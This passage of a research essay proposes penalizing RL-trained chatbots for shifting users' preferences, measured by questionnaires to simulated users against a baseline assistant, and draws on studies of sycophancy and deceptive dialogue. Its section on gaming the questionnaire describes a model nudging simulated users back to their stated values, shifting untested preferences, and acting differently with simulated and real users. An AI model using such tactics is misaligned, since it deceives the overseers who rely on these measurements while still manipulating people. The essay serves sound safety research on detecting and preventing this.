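2. Run several conversations between this user and the model in training, and score each one with the usual reward, such as a predicted user rating.
3. Run the same number of conversations between the same user and a baseline assistant that never changes.
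4. After every conversation, ask the user the same fixed questions about what they value.
5. Average the answers for each assistant, and subtract a penalty for the difference from the reward.
6. Update the model by reinforcement learning over whole conversations, and repeat with other users.

Let $R(\pi,u)$ be the average reward that model $\pi$ earns with user $u$, and let $\bar q_j(\pi,u)$ be that user's average answer to question $j$ afterwards. With baseline assistant $\pi_0$ and penalty weight $\lambda$, the training objective is

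$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_u\Big[R(\pi,u) - \lambda \sum_j \big|\bar q_j(\pi,u) - \bar q_j(\pi_0,u)\big|\Big].$$

The difference has to be calculated separately for each user, because opposite shifts would cancel out in an average over everyone.

A simulated user, unlike a real person, can have the same conversation twice from the same starting point. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them, and that they express different preferences when choosing between options than when rating or pricing them. With a simulated user, the developer can keep questions about preferences from affecting the original conversation by asking them in a copy and then discarding it. Doing this after every message would show which reply caused a shift.

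The woman considering a better-paid job in a city where her partner doesn't want to live rates the importance of three things from 1 to 6. The reward is a rating out of 10.

| | Career success | Being near her partner | Secure income | Shift from baseline | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | | |
| After the baseline assistant | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | |
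| After an enthusiastic version of the model | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| After a balanced version of the model | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

Without a penalty, training favors the enthusiastic version. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that version scores 8.0 − 1.1 = 6.9 and the balanced one scores 7.4 − 0.1 = 7.3. The balanced version scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3. If the developer had measured the shift from the answers she gave before any conversation, the enthusiastic version's shift would have been 2.7, but 0.5 of that also occurs when she discusses the problem with the baseline assistant.

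Chance variation also produces a penalty. If a user's answer to one question varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.5, the answers from two conversations with the same assistant will differ by 0.56 on average. When answers are averaged over 16 conversations on each side, the average difference is still 0.14. A developer can estimate this amount by comparing two batches of baseline conversations, then subtract it from the penalty.

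### Why staying close to a reference model is not enough

Developers who train language models on human ratings usually include a penalty already. It limits how far the model can stray from a reference model, typically the version from before this training. For a conversation so far, $x$, and a reply, $y$, the penalized reward is

$$R(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

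This penalty depends only on how probable each reply is under the two models. Suppose half of the reference model's replies urge the woman to take the job and half urge her to stay. A new model that gives only the replies in favor of the job, with the same relative frequencies, makes each of them twice as likely. The penalty is $\beta \ln 2$, or about $0.7\beta$, however long the replies are. If a harmless change of style made each of 300 word fragments 2% more likely, the penalty would be about $5.9\beta$, more than eight times as much. The reference model may also influence people, and staying close to it preserves that influence.

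*PRISM-X* (2026) shows how much fine-tuning can change a model despite such a limit. Kirk, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on ratings from people in 75 countries. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of replies and limits drift with the same ratio of probabilities. Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of these people compared the fine-tuned models with the original without knowing which was which.

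People preferred the fine-tuned models to the models without this training. The fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more relationship-seeking, by 0.63 points. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait. Among replies of the same length that were alike in other respects, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale. A larger $\beta$ would presumably have weakened these traits, but it would also have limited improvements such as more specific answers. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether the conversations changed what participants wanted.

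### The nearest published training run

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) penalized a model for leaving its listener with false beliefs. In the training task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Language models play both roles, and only the seller knows the truth about five features, such as whether there is a garage. Another language model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer believes.

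The penalty is based on what they call belief misalignment. If $\phi$ lists the true features, $b_0$ the buyer's beliefs at the start and $b_n$ the beliefs after the seller's $n$ messages, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\lVert \phi - b_n\rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0\rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the errors over all the features. Suppose that the house has no garage and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance of one. An honest answer in a single message lowers this to 5%, and a lie raises it to 95%. Both change the belief by 45 points, but the misalignment is −0.45 for the honest answer and +0.45 for the lie.

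The table gives some of the results for the house task, with both measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Training for task reward only, with an algorithm called KTO | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Training against misalignment, with proximal policy optimization | 0.40 | 0.11 |

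The last model misled buyers 78% less than the ordinary one. Abdulhai and colleagues call the loss of task performance insignificant, though the task reward fell by about a quarter. The penalty may not have caused this drop, because the model they trained with KTO for task reward alone did no better. Imitating filtered conversations removed about half of the misalignment with almost no loss of reward, so a developer might try that before reinforcement learning.

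### Separating information from steering

Abdulhai and colleagues could tell informing from misleading because whether the house has a garage is a matter of fact. No such fact settles how much the woman ought to care about her career, so a penalty on preference shifts can measure only the size of a change. It would penalize a chatbot for telling her something true that changed her priorities. Abdulhai and colleagues reject an earlier deception metric because it also measures only the size of a change.

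The developer can reduce this problem by asking about facts and values in separate questions. The developer would score the factual answers against the truth and compare only the answers about values with the baseline. "Would you take the job?" is a poor question for either purpose because the answer depends on both the respondent's factual beliefs and their values.

Even so, new facts can change what someone values. One remedy would be to give the simulated user the same fact sheet after both conversations, just before the questionnaire. If the enthusiastic model had made career success more important to the user by mentioning a likely promotion, the user who talked to the baseline assistant would then learn about the promotion too. If the gap on that question fell from 1.3 to 0.4, information would probably account for 0.9 of the original gap, and emphasis, flattery or pressure for the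 rest.

The developer has to write the fact sheet in advance. If the sheet listed whatever facts the trained model had mentioned, a model that gave the user only the arguments for moving would incur little penalty, because the baseline user would read the same one-sided list. A sheet written in advance will still omit some relevant facts. A simulated user may also follow whatever it read last.

### Whether simulated users change their minds as people do

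According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), most research on language models as stand-ins for people compares fixed opinions, and much less of it examines how the models revise a view after an argument. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that every model tested failed to reproduce the initial views of the people it was imitating. When the models weren't given those people's real views as a starting point, their changes of mind also differed significantly from the human ones. Demographic details and personality traits did not significantly help. A developer should therefore start each simulated user from a real person's answers to the actual questionnaire, instead of from a description such as "a 34-year-old nurse".

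The same research found that language models change their stated views more often than people do, but in smaller steps. This affects the choice of penalty. Ten users who each shift by 0.1 have the same total shift as ten users of whom one shifts by 1 and the rest do not shift. If the developer squared the differences, the ten small shifts would add up to 0.1 and the single large one would count for 1, so a persuasive model would look ten times safer with simulated users than with real ones. The formula above avoids this particular error by using absolute differences.

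A simulated user's preferences can also drift on their own. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Comparing two assistants removes this drift only if it is equal in both conversations, and a model that keeps users talking longer would probably cause more of it.

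Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as people did overall, but they predicted individuals poorly, picking the participant's favorite in 32% of trials when guessing would have been right in 25%. People's own ratings matched their top choice 69% of the time. The bigger problem for this penalty is that when a model became more relationship-seeking, real people tended to respond in kind in their next message, and the simulated users did not. A penalty based on simulated users could therefore miss the growth in desire for AI companionship.

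The simulated users were also far more sycophantic than real people (3.4 against 1.2 on a ten-point scale), so they may be persuaded too easily by arguments and respond too little to warmth. Kirk and colleagues point out that GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly naive simulator and that newer methods are more advanced. One of these trains simulated users to stay in character, which makes them more consistent but might also teach them not to change their minds. The measured shift would then be too small.

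Before training, a developer can test the simulated users on experiments with known results. In the experiment on value priorities, for example, the simulated users should shift toward personal aims, and the shift should fade by the next task. The test works best with unpublished experiments, since a language model's training data may include descriptions of the published ones.

### How a model could game the questionnaire

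Reinforcement learning tends to find the easiest way to reduce a penalty, which here may be to change users' questionnaire answers while influencing them just as much. PRISM-X's simulated users often repeated their written profiles word for word. A user that answers the questionnaire by copying its profile will report no shift, whatever the assistant said. The model in training could learn to encourage this by ending each conversation with a reminder of the user's stated values. It might argue for the new job for ten messages and then tell the woman that being near her partner matters most to her, as she said at the start. The simulated user would then report her original priorities, but a real woman might already have decided to resign.

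The model could also shift preferences that the questionnaire doesn't cover. A developer can make this harder by drawing the questions at random from a large pool, varying their wording and order, and asking them at unpredictable points. The developer should also keep some questions, and at least one simulator built on a different language model, out of training. If the measured shift decreases on the training questions but not on the reserved ones, the model has overfit to the training questions.

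Real and simulated users are easy to tell apart. Kirk and colleagues rated messages for naturalness, meaning how informal, brief and imperfect they were, and human messages scored 7.3 out of 10 while simulated ones scored 2.3. A model could learn restraint with simulated users, who are polished and talkative, and lose it with real ones, without any intention to deceive. The assistants in their experiment were more sycophantic toward the simulated users than toward the real ones. The final test therefore has to use people, compare the same chatbot before and after training with the penalty, and include a questionnaire some weeks later.

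### Personalization and the choice of baseline assistant

Many chatbots now receive a profile of the user and memories of earlier conversations. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with the profile, with the memories, with both, and with neither. On average, this information worsened irrelevant personalization by 45.9%, the narrowing of advice by 41.7% and sycophancy by 61.7%.

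To measure narrowing, they combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the options from the answers given to all 50 users, about 20 in total, and marked the ones that would be useful to each user. They then calculated the share of each user's useful options that the personalized reply included. If 12 options would help the woman and the chatbot mentions 4 of them, the share is 33%. They also tested whether the omissions depended on traits such as gender, age or economic status.

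A penalty on shifts from people's initial preferences would favor narrow advice, which may leave those preferences unchanged. The design above avoids this if the baseline assistant can't access the profile or memories. Suppose the baseline assistant mentions a part-time role that the woman hadn't considered, and she comes to value free time more. A personalized model that omits this option would leave her preferences as they were, and would be penalized for the difference from the baseline.

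Wang and colleagues measured replies but did not measure changes in the people who read them. In PRISM-X, people rated a model personalized by fine-tuning only 1.5 points higher out of 100 than one trained on everyone's ratings together, so a developer worried about the side effects of this personalization could give it up and lose little in ratings.

### Tutors and therapists

A penalty on false beliefs allows honest persuasion. In another of Abdulhai and colleagues' tasks, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to live more healthily. A nutritionist who relied on true statements would incur no penalty for false beliefs, but would lose reward for succeeding if preference shifts were penalized.

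The same happens to a tutor. Suppose a student's interest in algebra starts at 2 out of 6 and would rise to 2.2 with the baseline assistant or to 4 with a gifted AI tutor. The gifted tutor's penalty is $1.8\lambda$, and a tutor that slightly bored the student would receive a smaller one. If the baseline were instead a good human tutor who raised the student's interest to 3.6, the gifted tutor's penalty would be only $0.4\lambda$.

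Alternatively, the developer could exempt changes that the user has asked for. A man might tell an AI therapist that he wants to care less about other people's approval. If the importance of approval then falls from 5 to 3 and the importance of seeing friends falls from 5 to 4, the penalty counts only the second change. He should make the request on a form outside the conversation, because otherwise the model could reduce its penalty by talking users into giving permission.

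Asking users beforehand which changes they want suits a tutor better than a therapist. Patients often discover during treatment what they want to change, so a form they filled in at the start will be out of date. Some never ask to change. A man who denies he has a drinking problem, for example, will not list it. Nobody appears to have measured how much a penalty of this kind would reduce learning or recovery.

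### What developers' rules say about influence

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, addresses influence on users. In February 2025, OpenAI said its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". The October 2026 revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, names human agency as one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also be objective by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

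*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user would respond to relevant information or more time to think, and may raise these points, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. This is close to the ideal of a good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed, and it rules out optimizing for an imagined, better-informed version of the user without the user's knowledge.

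Another change may weaken the protection. Users could not previously override the rule on controlling side effects, but Mowshowitz reports that they now can. He notes that this may make no practical difference. But if a change in a user's values counts as a side effect, the model is influencing the same person who can waive the rule.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own rules, using those developers' models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Such a test evaluates what a model writes, so a judge reading the transcript could check whether a chatbot gave the woman reasons both to move and to stay, but not whether she came away caring less about her partner. OpenAI does not appear to have published any measurement of such effects on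 users. A developer could add the questionnaire and the baseline assistant to its existing tests, without using them in training, and compare each new release with the same baseline.
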